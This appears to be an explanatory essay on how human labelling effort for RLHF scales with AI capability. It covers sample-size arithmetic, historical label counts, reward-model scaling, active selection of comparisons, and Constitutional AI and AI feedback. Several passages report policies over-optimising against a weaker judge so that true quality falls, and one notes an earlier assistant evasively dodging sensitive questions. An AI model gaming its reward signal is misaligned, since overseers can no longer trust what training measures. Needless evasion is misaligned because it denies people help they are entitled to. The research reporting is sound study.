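Developers may also respond to longer tasks by labelling fewer of them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a tradeoff between collecting feedback efficiently and including long conversations, and argues that this tradeoff will tend to make RLHF less effective in long conversations. If developers label fewer long tasks, H might barely rise while people's influence over the longest tasks weakens, so flat spending on labellers' wages wouldn't show that more labels were unnecessary.

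### Scarcer expertise

Harder work needs better-qualified judges, but their qualifications mostly affect the hourly wage, w, which isn't part of H. Experts may even need fewer hours, because they can spot a bad answer sooner.

The wage increase is also mainly a one-off. Replacing generalists, who earn $15 to $25 an hour, with experts, who earn $75 to $200, multiplies the wage by about seven at the midpoints of those ranges. A developer makes that switch once in each task area. After that, wages would keep rising with capability only if the same experts were paid more each time the model improved.

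The supply of qualified labellers can matter more than their price. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, consider cases in which people can still judge a model's work, but only a small group can do it well or a full evaluation takes too long to repeat for every answer. For example, if a speciality has 500 qualified people who will each spare two hours a week, they supply 52,000 hours a year, enough for about 19,000 judgements of 2.7 hours each. If the model would benefit from more, the developer can get them only if higher pay persuades people to give more of their time.

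### Rarer errors

A developer who wants to show that a model rarely makes a certain mistake has to look at more answers as the mistake becomes rarer. Suppose people check n randomly chosen answers and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which that probability is 5%:

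(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. With 300 clean answers, a developer can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more, and ruling out 0.1% takes 3,000. One failure in 3,000 answers raises the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. To bring it back to 0.1%, the developer would need about 4,700 answers in total, with no further failures.

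If capability means reliability, measured as the average number of answers between failures, the effort needed to test a model grows in direct proportion to its capability. A model that fails half as often takes twice as many answers to test to the same standard. METR faces a related problem. One reason it doesn't report the time horizon at 99% success is that an accurate figure would require many more tasks.

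The rule applies to random testing, but a developer can find failures faster by looking for them. In Meta's safety work for Llama 2-Chat, labelers wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers. Such prompts help find training examples but don't directly show how often the failure occurs in normal use. A developer can also test the same 3,000 answers for several kinds of failure at once, so n needn't rise with the number of kinds.

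The rule also assumes that people notice every failure they read. *Open Problems* cites an experiment in which people checked model-written summaries with no time limit and missed over half of the critical errors. If readers catch only half of the failures, they must read 6,000 answers without finding one to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. Reading more answers will not reveal a kind of failure that they never recognise.

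Ordinary comparisons become less informative too. Llama 2's labelers recorded whether the answer they chose was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better than the other. As the model improved, they rated a growing share of their choices only negligibly better. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with them on 80.7% of the pairs with a significantly better answer, but only 54.7% of those with a negligibly better one. Closer results also take more comparisons to detect, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Detecting that a new model wins 52% of the time takes about four times as many comparisons as detecting that it wins 54%.

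### Stale labels

Labels become outdated when the policy's outputs no longer resemble the ones people compared, as happened in the 2017 Pong experiment. Meta collected labels for Llama 2-Chat every week, and before each new round of training it gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers.

Ye and Benton measured the value of fresh expert judgements, using a strong AI model in place of the human expert. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments. First they had the expert model score every answer during training, which took on the order of 100,000 judgements, and treated each model's improvement as the most it could achieve. They then replaced the expert with a weaker judge. The expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps. Even at the best checkpoint they found, Qwen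 had made only 8% of the possible improvement and Haiku 39%.

In the most successful version, the researchers paused at regular intervals to collect the expert's written assessments of the latest answers and retrain the judge on them. Both models then made the full improvement, Qwen with a third as many expert judgements and Haiku with a tenth as many. A judge trained only on the expert's scores, without the written reasoning, was much easier to over-optimise against.

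A less demanding version left the judge's weights alone and used the expert's assessments to rewrite its instructions. It achieved at most 35% of the possible improvement, and most of the gain came early. This version used most of its expert judgements to choose between sets of instructions and to detect over-optimisation. Human experts would probably be slower and less consistent than the model that replaced them, so the amount of effort saved may differ in practice. Still, the experiment shows that some of the effort must go into detecting when the existing labels have stopped working.

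Staleness by itself makes effort grow far more slowly than capability. Suppose a developer releases a new model each time capability doubles and has to collect a complete new set of labels for each one. If the effort per model stays the same, total effort grows logarithmically with capability. A tenfold rise in capability is 3.3 doublings, so it takes about three more sets of labels, and a hundredfold rise takes between six and seven. Staleness leads to linear growth only if each set is also larger or slower to produce than the last, in which case one of the other terms is responsible.

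Developers can keep using some old labels. Meta mixed public comparisons of other models' answers into its training data and saw no harm from them. A label showing that people prefer a polite refusal to a rude one probably stays useful for years, but a label comparing two attempts at a mathematical proof is of little use once the model no longer makes the kind of mistake they contain.

### Why better models might need fewer labels

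The formula doesn't include parameter count. Meta used one collection of preference labels for Llama 2-Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For much of the process, only the largest model produced candidate answers for the reward model to choose from, and the smaller models then trained on the chosen answers.

A better starting model may also need fewer labels to reach a given standard. It has already seen many examples of good and bad writing in pretraining, so labels mostly have to indicate which kind people want. Meta found something similar when collecting the example answers that people write before the comparison stage. It stopped at 27,540, after noticing that the model's own answers were often as good as the human-written ones, and moved the effort into comparisons. Larger reward models also learned more from the same number of labels. The exponent b in the formula could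 therefore be negative.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) gives a different reason to expect slower growth in labelling. Larger policies gained less from RLHF, and adding more data soon brought little further benefit, so developers have less reason to buy extra labels. But a small improvement doesn't prove that the model already does what people want. The gains may be limited by the reward model or by what labellers can see.

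Some researchers think the numbers are small enough not to matter. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, a forum post, describes a default view in the field that a few thousand samples, or a written constitution, are about enough, and that developers could pay for far more if they had to. The post offers no measurements. Leike's talk includes a more extreme possibility, in which people label only tasks they can judge well and hope the model applies the same values to everything else. Leike was sceptical but thought it worth testing. If it worked, the length and difficulty of a model's hardest tasks would not affect t.

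Developers can also choose more carefully which answers people see. *RLTHF* describes a method in which a language model labels most of the data and people correct only the cases it is likely to get wrong, with results comparable to full human labelling. Such methods change the terms of the formula, so a developer who uses them can avoid the growth in effort that the linear argument predicts. This doesn't show that the argument was wrong about ordinary RLHF.

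The argument that labelling effort grows with capability is strongest for answers that are long, hard to check by machine and slow for people to judge. It is weakest for short answers on familiar subjects, where a better model may need less correction. Total effort would grow linearly only if the increase on the first kind of answer, minus the savings on the second, happened to be proportional to the gain in capability.

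### Label counts since 2017

Published projects have used more labels over time, but not steadily. These projects also include WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in 2021 to answer questions by searching the web, and a general assistant that Anthropic trained in 2022 to be helpful and harmless.

| Project | Year | Human judgements | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated backflip | 2017 | 900 | Video clips of one robot |
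| OpenAI's first language tasks | 2019 | Up to 60,000 per task | Summaries and continued stories |
| OpenAI's summarisation work | 2020 | 176,625 | Summaries |
| WebGPT | 2021 | 13,333 | Answers with web sources |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | About 33,000 rankings | Four to nine answers at a time |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2022 | 166,353 | Replies in a conversation |
| Llama 2-Chat | 2023 | 1,418,091 | Replies in a conversation |

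The figures for OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work, WebGPT and Anthropic's assistant come from Meta's count of public datasets, so they may differ from the number each developer used in training.

The number of judgements rises almost 1,600-fold from the first row to the last, but this is weak evidence for the linear argument, because a robot learning one trick and an assistant answering questions about anything differ in almost every way. The units also differ between rows. InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contain between 198,000 pairs (if every ranking had four answers) and 1.19 million (if every ranking had nine). InstructGPT therefore used far fewer labels than Anthropic's assistant if each ranking counts as one label, but possibly several times as many if each pair does.

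WebGPT is a counterexample to the idea that bigger models need more labels. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters, compared with 6.7 billion for the largest model in the 2020 summarisation work. But WebGPT's public dataset is only about a thirteenth of the size of the summarisation dataset. Judging a researched answer takes longer than judging a short summary, so the difference in labelling hours was probably smaller than the difference in dataset size.

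Anthropic's assistant and Llama 2-Chat are the closest match, since both teams wanted a general assistant and collected labels on helpfulness and safety. Meta's dataset has 8.5 times as many comparisons, and its examples are much longer, so it contains about 30 times as much text. Using this difference as evidence that effort grows with capability would require showing how much more capable Llama 2-Chat was, and that it needed all those labels. Meta reported that its reward model was still improving with more data when collection ended, so the extra labels were of some use, but this doesn't establish how many the finished assistant needed.

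Meta's weekly records for Llama 2-Chat suggest that labelling can also grow for reasons other than model capability. The first batch held 5,561 comparisons and the fourteenth held 249,356, about 45 times as many. The average example grew from 547 tokens to 1,008 over the same period, partly because Meta asked for longer conversations. The model improved during those weeks, but Meta attributes the larger batches to hiring more labelers and to labelers getting faster with practice.

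Comparable totals for the leading models of 2026 do not seem to be public. To test the linear claim properly, a developer would have to record labelling hours for several generations of models, measure the models on the same capability scale and hold the quality of the result constant. No developer appears to have published such a record.

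## How much each further label improves the model

In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, then fell. They could predict how this curve changed with the size of the reward model, but not with the number of labels. The effect of the number of labels matters more for labelling effort, because it determines how many comparisons (n in the formula for H) a developer has to buy for a given improvement.

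They found that reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that point, all the models improved with more labels, and the larger ones generally improved faster, though no simple formula described the improvement. Training on the same labels four times gave no better result than training on them once, while a single pass through four times as many labels gave a substantially better one.

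Experiments with human labels had already shown that a reward model's accuracy rises slowly as labels are added. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI researchers trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the labels raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 labels is three doublings, so the extra 56,000 labels raised accuracy by about 3.3 points. At the same rate, another 3.3 points would take 448,000 more labels.

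In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues fitted a similar curve to Anthropic's labels on helpfulness. Each doubling of the labels added about one percentage point of accuracy, although the curve didn't fit another dataset. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's reward models were still improving after more than a million comparisons. This may be because accuracy that rises by a fixed amount per doubling never levels off.

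### Labels, prompts and taste

The early plateau in *Does RLHF Scale?* is weaker evidence about labels than it first appears, because the researchers were using a larger supply of prompts (more than 200,000) to train the policy, and the reward model scored the responses without any new human judgements. The reward model's scores kept rising throughout, but results on mathematics and coding tests levelled off early. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% noticeably lowered performance, which the researchers attributed to a shortage of good prompts.

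Extra data for the reward model was more useful. *Does RLHF Scale?* used 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each, and tested adding either more questions or more solutions per question. Both helped, but adding questions helped more for the same amount of data. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore usually spread labels over many prompts. The study's labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not hold for matters of taste.

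Extra data seems to improve a reward model's ability to spot bad answers more reliably than its ability to predict taste. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and counted the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. As the data grew, the models steadily improved at spotting planted errors and well-written answers that missed the point, but not at predicting the preferences of small groups of people or AI judges. Wang and colleagues suspect style is partly responsible, because some of those groups favoured longer or richer answers while the reward models were becoming more neutral about style.

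Wang and colleagues also found that a reward model trained first on votes and then on paid preference labels generalised better than one trained on the labels alone. The advantage was larger when there were fewer labels.

### A limit on what labels can buy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the relation that Gao and colleagues had left unclear. In a simplified model of RLHF, they proved that

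gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The gain is the amount by which training raises the average true quality of the policy's answers. M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence budget, and σ is the standard deviation of quality across possible answers. The overlap p is the fraction of all possible answers that are suitable for a given prompt, so it roughly measures how useful labels collected for one prompt are for another. The logarithm is natural, and "min" means the smaller of the two quantities sets the limit.

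In this model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution. The starting policy chooses among the suitable answers without information about their quality, so the expected quality of its choice is the mean. The trained policy uses the comparisons to choose.

One half of the proof shows that K limits the gain, however good the labels are. Excellent answers are rare. The chance of finding one at least G standard deviations above average is roughly exp(−G²/2), so a policy that gives such answers routinely has to make them about exp(G²/2) times as likely as before. The divergence is roughly the logarithm of that factor, or G²/2. A budget of K therefore allows a G of about √(2K). The formal proof uses an inequality from information theory to show that, for any positive number t,

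gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t is √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K).

The other half shows that M limits the gain, however large the budget is. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. Nobody has compared the remaining answers, so choosing one gives average quality. The policy can't do better than choose the best of the 2pM answers, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers the case where all the compared answers are worse than average and the policy chooses an uncompared one instead. This limit would apply even if the policy knew the exact quality of every answer in the dataset, so within the model neither more careful labelers nor a better reward model can raise it.

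A developer can get fairly close to the limit. Comparing every pair among m answers takes about m²/2 comparisons, so M comparisons are enough to rank about √(2M) answers and find the best. Ranking far fewer than 2M answers reduces the gain surprisingly little, because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M. Aouad and colleagues show that, for large datasets and budgets, the best gain is within a factor of √2 (about 1.4) of the limit. The same holds when labels contain random mistakes, although averaging out the mistakes takes more comparisons.

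The model's least realistic assumption is that answers are unrelated, so learning that A beats B gives no information about C. But developers train reward models because they expect them to generalise to answers people haven't compared. The proof alone therefore can't show that real training follows the formula.

### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the shape of the curve using a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human labelers. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and had a small language model write 600 answers to each. They paired the answers to get 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in all. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels.

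For each of 128 new prompts, each trained reward model picked the answer it rated highest from a set of up to 8,192. The researchers varied the number of answers and recorded the highest true quality each reward model achieved, so the results exclude any drop from over-optimisation as the number increased further.

The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M. With the smallest reward model and clean labels, this curve explained 99% of the variation, compared with 80% for a curve based on √M and 57% for a straight line. It explained 97–99% across all three model sizes with clean labels. Noisy labels were tested only on the two smaller sizes, where it explained 95–96% when random noise had changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm, which rises somewhat faster, fitted almost as well with clean labels and slightly better with noisy ones. The experiment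 is therefore strong evidence against anything like a straight line, but much weaker evidence about which slowly rising curve is right.

The way Aouad and colleagues added labels may also have affected the curve. They added prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. If prompt variety matters as much as *Does RLHF Scale?* suggests, a developer who collected one comparison on each of 300,000 prompts could see a different pattern. The reward models selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written, and the researchers left policy training and human labels to future work.

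### A hundred times as many labels

The formula is easiest to use with p at one half, because 2pM is then simply M. If the divergence budget is large enough not to matter, 10,000 labels allow a gain of up to

√(2 × log 10,000) ≈ 4.29

standard deviations, and 1,000,000 labels allow 5.26. A hundred times as many labels therefore raise the attainable gain by about 22%. At the 2023 price of $0.67, the extra 990,000 labels would cost about $663,000. At the $16 per judgement in *JudgmentBench*, they would cost $15.8 million.

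The developer also has to let the policy move further from its starting point. The useful divergence budget rises from 9.2 to 13.8 units, and a developer who bought all the labels but kept the budget at 10 would get only 4% more than before. Letting the policy diverge much further than the labels can support risks over-optimisation.

The 22% depends somewhat on the overlap. If only 1% of possible answers suit a given prompt, the same hundredfold increase raises the limit by 37%, from a lower starting point. If gains followed the logarithm instead of its square root, the 22% would become 50%, since log 1,000,000 is 1.5 times log 10,000.

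Rearranging the formula gives the smallest number of labels that could produce a given gain. With p at one half:

| Gain over the starting model | Fewest labels | Increase from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 90 | |
| 4 standard deviations | 3,000 | 33 times |
| 5 standard deviations | 268,000 | 90 times |
| 6 standard deviations | 66 million | 245 times |

Each further standard deviation of improvement multiplies the total number of labels needed, and by a larger factor than the last, rather than adding a fixed number as in a linear relation. A developer who tried to keep improving one model through labelling alone would therefore soon run out of money.

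### Collecting labels during training

Aouad and colleagues' limit applies when the developer chooses all the comparisons without any information about which answers are good. The developer can instead use the first labels to decide what to ask next. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, combined four changes of this kind at Google DeepMind. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. As a baseline, they ran ordinary offline RLHF, which collects every label on the starting model's answers before training begins.

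The first change was online updating. Labels arrived in batches of 64. After each batch, the researchers adjusted the reward model slightly, then the policy, and had the new policy write the answers for the next batch. This kept the labelled answers similar to those the current policy would write.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, human labelers preferred the summarising policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time over one trained only on labels for the original model's answers. Fresh labels brought no such advantage on simple style tasks. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model in each, should add βd log k to true quality, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and β is a constant. By this formula, going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so fresh labels also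 have diminishing returns. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round.

The second change prevents a common failure in which online training goes well for a while and then collapses. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to the policy's training signal for each answer. Without the nudge, that signal is the predicted chance that the answer beats its rival, minus one half. If the reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of winning, its signal is +0.2 and its rival's is −0.2. A nudge of 0.01 would make these +0.21 and −0.19, so training encourages the better answer slightly more than it discourages the worse one. Taking smaller training steps or going back to an earlier version of the policy also prevented the collapse, but gave worse results.

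The third change lets the reward model estimate its own uncertainty. The researchers attached 100 small networks to it, each with different random starting values, and trained them on the same labels. The networks' predictions tend to be similar when the labels are enough to determine the answer and to differ when they aren't. Because the networks reuse most of the main reward model, they increased its size by less than 5%.

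The last change uses that uncertainty to choose the comparisons. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, which make 120 possible pairs, and the labeler sees only the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most. This is often not the pair whose average prediction is closest to 50%. If every network gives an answer a 50% chance of winning, the two answers are probably about equally good and the label will be close to random. If half the networks give it a 10% chance and half give it 90%, the label shows which half predicted better.

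One of the researchers' prompts asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

With all four changes, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000. Earlier methods had typically needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as their baselines. Online updating did much better than offline RLHF even with randomly chosen pairs, so the choice of which pairs to label explains only part of the tenfold reduction.

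The researchers also projected that a million well-chosen labels would match a billion offline ones, a 1,000-fold reduction. They got this figure by extending curves fitted to their results. A billion is 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment, so a small error in either curve could change the ratio greatly.

The choices also came from a simulator, not from people. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback scored the answers, and the researchers drew each choice at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The same simulator judged the finished policies. Real labelers get tired, misunderstand instructions and share blind spots. Their mistakes don't follow the formula that a reward model trained on their choices assumes, so the saving could easily be smaller with people.

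Online updating would also change how labelers work. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and training has to wait for each one. If 64 people are on call and each judgement takes two minutes, the total wait is about ten and a half hours, which is manageable. If each judgement takes an hour, the total wait is 13 days, assuming experts are available around the clock.

### Choosing pairs can fail

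Other experiments give conflicting results on how much it helps to choose which pairs to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used estimates of uncertainty to select answers for labelling, and introduced two methods that favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. These methods matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels.

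*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from selecting which response pairs to label. The tests used online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on labels without a separate reward model. The selection method chose the prompts on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied quality. Picking pairs at random did about as well on helpfulness, harmlessness and following instructions. Selection also made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. A developer might accept slower training if it saved hours of a lawyer's time, but these tests showed no consistent saving.

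Oh and colleagues think modern models already know so much from pretraining that almost any sample of their answers is informative enough. If so, the potential saving may shrink as models improve. But they tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, with labels from AI judges. Their method also lacked a separate reward model, and Asghari and colleagues couldn't get competitive results without one. So these experiments don't refute the tenfold saving, but they show that it depends on the setup.

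Deliberately selecting pairs did make training more stable in one case. When Oh and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, using randomly chosen pairs sometimes severely reduced its general ability. Benchmark accuracy fell by an average of about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, but stayed almost unchanged with deliberately selected pairs. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

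A clever rule for choosing which answers to compare can also choose uninformative comparisons. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, studied algorithms that favour answers whose quality is uncertain but might be high. In their example, one answer is good and two others are equally poor. If the early comparisons leave out the good answer, the algorithm can keep comparing the two poor ones, which never reveals that both are worse than the good one. Li and Yan proved that this has a substantial chance of continuing for an exponentially long time. They propose instead comparing an answer from the latest policy with one from the previous policy, so that the labels show whether the latest change was an improvement.

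Developers can choose who labels a comparison as well as which comparisons to label. Liu and colleagues describe methods that pick the labeller whose expertise should make the answer most useful, and one that selects the labeller and the comparison together. This could save expensive hours of labelling in medicine or law, where some labellers' judgements are much more informative than others'.

### What this means for the linear claim

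Aouad and colleagues' formula measures improvement over one starting model. A new generation usually starts from a higher level because of better pretraining, which requires no preference labels. If the developer wants RLHF to add the same gain to each generation, then under the formula each generation needs the same number of labels, provided that σ and p don't change. The exponent b in the earlier notation, where n grows as C^b, would then be zero. If the developer wants labels to add an ever larger gain, no fixed exponent is large enough.

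The number of labels needed can grow linearly with capability if capability means breadth. The number of labels, M, appears in the formula only in the product pM, so if p halves, M has to double to keep the gain the same. This could happen if a new model handled twice as many unrelated kinds of request, because each label would then be relevant to half as large a share of them. But p is a simplification that Aouad and colleagues didn't measure, and labels can carry over well to other kinds of request. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a reward model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board predicted general human preferences about as well as one trained on the whole site.

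A stronger model's answers may also differ less in quality, which would make σ smaller and every label less valuable. *Does RLHF Scale?* reports a result consistent with this. With the same reward model, RLHF raised average reasoning scores by 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy but only 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. A developer might respond by buying more labels to make up the difference, or fewer because they are no longer worth the money. Predicting how labelling effort grows therefore requires knowing what standard the developer is trying to reach, as well as how quickly returns diminish.

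Choosing better questions reduces n, but people still make all the remaining judgements. The saving in hours may be smaller than the saving in labels if the informative pairs take longer to judge. Longer tasks can also quickly cancel the saving. If checking takes a fixed share of the time a task takes, a year of growth at METR's rate makes the longest tasks take ten times as long to judge, which would cancel a tenfold cut in the number of labels on those tasks.

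## How AI feedback replaces the person in each comparison

AI feedback uses another model to do most of the judging, so developers can collect many more comparisons without paying for more human hours. People still have to tell the model what to look for, supply many of the prompts and check that its judgements make sense, though the amount of work left for them depends on the method.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

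In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic assistant to be harmless. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, instead of having people label which answers were harmful.

The procedure starts with an assistant that RLHF has already made helpful, even with harmful requests. The researchers give it prompts designed to provoke bad answers. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an invented app. The assistant then receives a fixed instruction to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it replies that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Given a second instruction to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advises against hacking the wifi.

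Each principle at this stage is a pair of instructions, one to criticise and one to revise. The researchers wrote 16 principles, and the assistant revised each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and for large models, leaving them out made no noticeable difference to how harmless the revisions were.

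The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers from the first assistant. The resulting model already avoided much of the harmful content, which left less for reinforcement learning to do.

The next stage used AI labels. The fine-tuned model generated two answers to each attack prompt. Another model received the conversation, both answers (A and B) and one of 16 further principles, such as an instruction to choose what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. The researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as its next token, then scaled them to add up to 100%. If A had a probability of 0.06 and B had 0.02, for example, the label would be 75% for A. These fractional labels worked much better than labels that recorded only the preferred answer.

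The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 AI labels for harmlessness and 135,296 human labels for helpfulness. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning against that reward model, as in ordinary RLHF.

In another version, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. It usually named a winner in its reasoning, so its labels came out close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers. Restricting every label to between 40% and 60% worked best.

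Crowdworkers who compared the finished models found that, at a given level of helpfulness, the ones trained with AI feedback were less harmful than the ones trained entirely on human labels. The new models also almost never dodged a sensitive question, which Anthropic's earlier assistant often did.

This comparison somewhat favours AI feedback. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier period, when labellers were not told to mark down evasive answers, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably rewarded evasion. The crowdworkers who tested the finished models were told to mark it down. The human labels therefore reflected a different goal from the one tested, so the result doesn't show that the AI judge applied the same instructions better than people would have.

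AI feedback let the researchers change the goal by writing new principles, without collecting a new set of human labels. They did this when over-trained models became too harsh, or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most attack prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or overreacting answers seemed to help, although somebody first had to read the answers and notice the problem.

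### The human work that remained

Bai and colleagues describe their constitution as having about ten principles, but the lists in the paper contain 16 for each stage. Human input also went well beyond the principles:

| Human input | Amount |
|---|---|
| Principles for revising answers | 16 |
| Principles for comparing answers | 16 |
| Attack prompts written by crowdworkers | 42,496 |
| Preference labels on helpfulness | 135,296 |
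| Test comparisons written by researchers | 438 |
| Crowdworkers' comparisons of finished models | 18,409 |

The researchers also wrote examples by hand to show the models the right format, and they started with a helpful assistant that had been trained with RLHF.

People supplied 43% of the labels behind the final reward model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the method is appealing because people mostly decide on principles instead of producing tens of thousands of labels. In this experiment, that was true of harmlessness but not of helpfulness. In the formula for H, AI feedback took over one task area and left the rest of D to people. Bai and colleagues expected that helpfulness training could eventually do without human labels too, but they didn't test this.

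AI took over more of the prompt writing. Crowdworkers wrote 23% of the attack prompts used in the first stage. The reinforcement learning stage added another 491,142 prompts written by a model, which reduced the human share to 6%.

The method also changes who makes the decisions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that designers choose principles specific enough to encode some of their own preferences, whereas ordinary RLHF gives labelers much thinner guidance. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and say a wider group should develop future ones. That would take more human time, but it wouldn't grow with the number of answers.

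### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI combined human and AI labels, so it couldn't show how well a policy would do if trained on AI labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested this on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they trained one policy on human labels and another on AI labels. The policies were small versions of Google's PaLM 2, and the largest version produced the AI labels.

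For summaries, the AI judge's prompt began with instructions much like those for human labelers, explaining what makes a summary coherent, accurate and complete. The post and the two summaries followed, with a request to explain which summary was better. The researchers added the judge's explanation to the prompt, ended it with "Preferred Summary=", and recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. With these instructions, having the judge explain its reasoning before choosing raised agreement with human labels slightly, from 77.4% to 78.0%. Adding eight worked examples without the explanation step lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

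The judge compared each pair of summaries in both orders. The largest model picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. Averaging the two results cancels part of this position bias. If summary A gets 80% when it comes first and 50% when second, its label is 65%.

The reward model learns from such a label by minimising

−0.65 × log P − 0.35 × log(1 − P)

where P is its predicted chance that A wins. This penalty is smallest when P is 0.65, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means that A's score should be log(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62, higher than B's. A label that recorded only the winner would keep pushing the two scores apart.

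Human raters then compared the trained policies with the starting models:

| Task and measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The starting model's replies were harmless 64% of the time. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the small gaps between human and AI labels were not statistically significant. When raters compared the two trained policies, they chose the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue. But the study had only about 2,000 test items across all its tasks, so it could easily have missed a real difference of a percentage point or two.

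On harmlessness, AI labels did significantly better than human labels, and it's not clear why. Harmlessness may be easier to describe in a short instruction than helpfulness. The human labels came from Anthropic's earlier work and may have rewarded evasion, but that wouldn't obviously explain the gap, because evasive replies are usually harmless.

The AI judge was much larger than the policy, so the policy might have improved only because it was learning from a more capable model. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the summarisation experiment with a judge the same size as the policy. This judge agreed with human labels only 62.7% of the time, but raters still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time. They preferred the policy trained with the larger judge 71% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

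Combining human and AI labels didn't help. A policy trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone in the same test. The difference was again not significant. Lee and colleagues suggest training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved policy's answers, but they didn't try it.

The researchers also tested a direct variant with no preference labels and no reward model. During training, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10. They weight each possible rating by the probability the judge gives it, so a judge that gives 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8 produces a score of 7.1. They then rescale the scores to between −1 and 1 and use them as the reward.

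In the direct variant, the judge reads the policy's latest answers, so no old labels can go stale. When both versions used the same small judge, raters preferred the direct variant's summaries to those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. In helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model that the policy started from, but raters still preferred the trained policy to that model 66% of the time. The disadvantage is that the judge has to run on every answer during training.

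None of the AI-labelled policies used human preference labels in training. But the researchers used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples for each task to compare possible judge prompts, and about 18,000 human ratings to test the finished policies.

### A revised cost model

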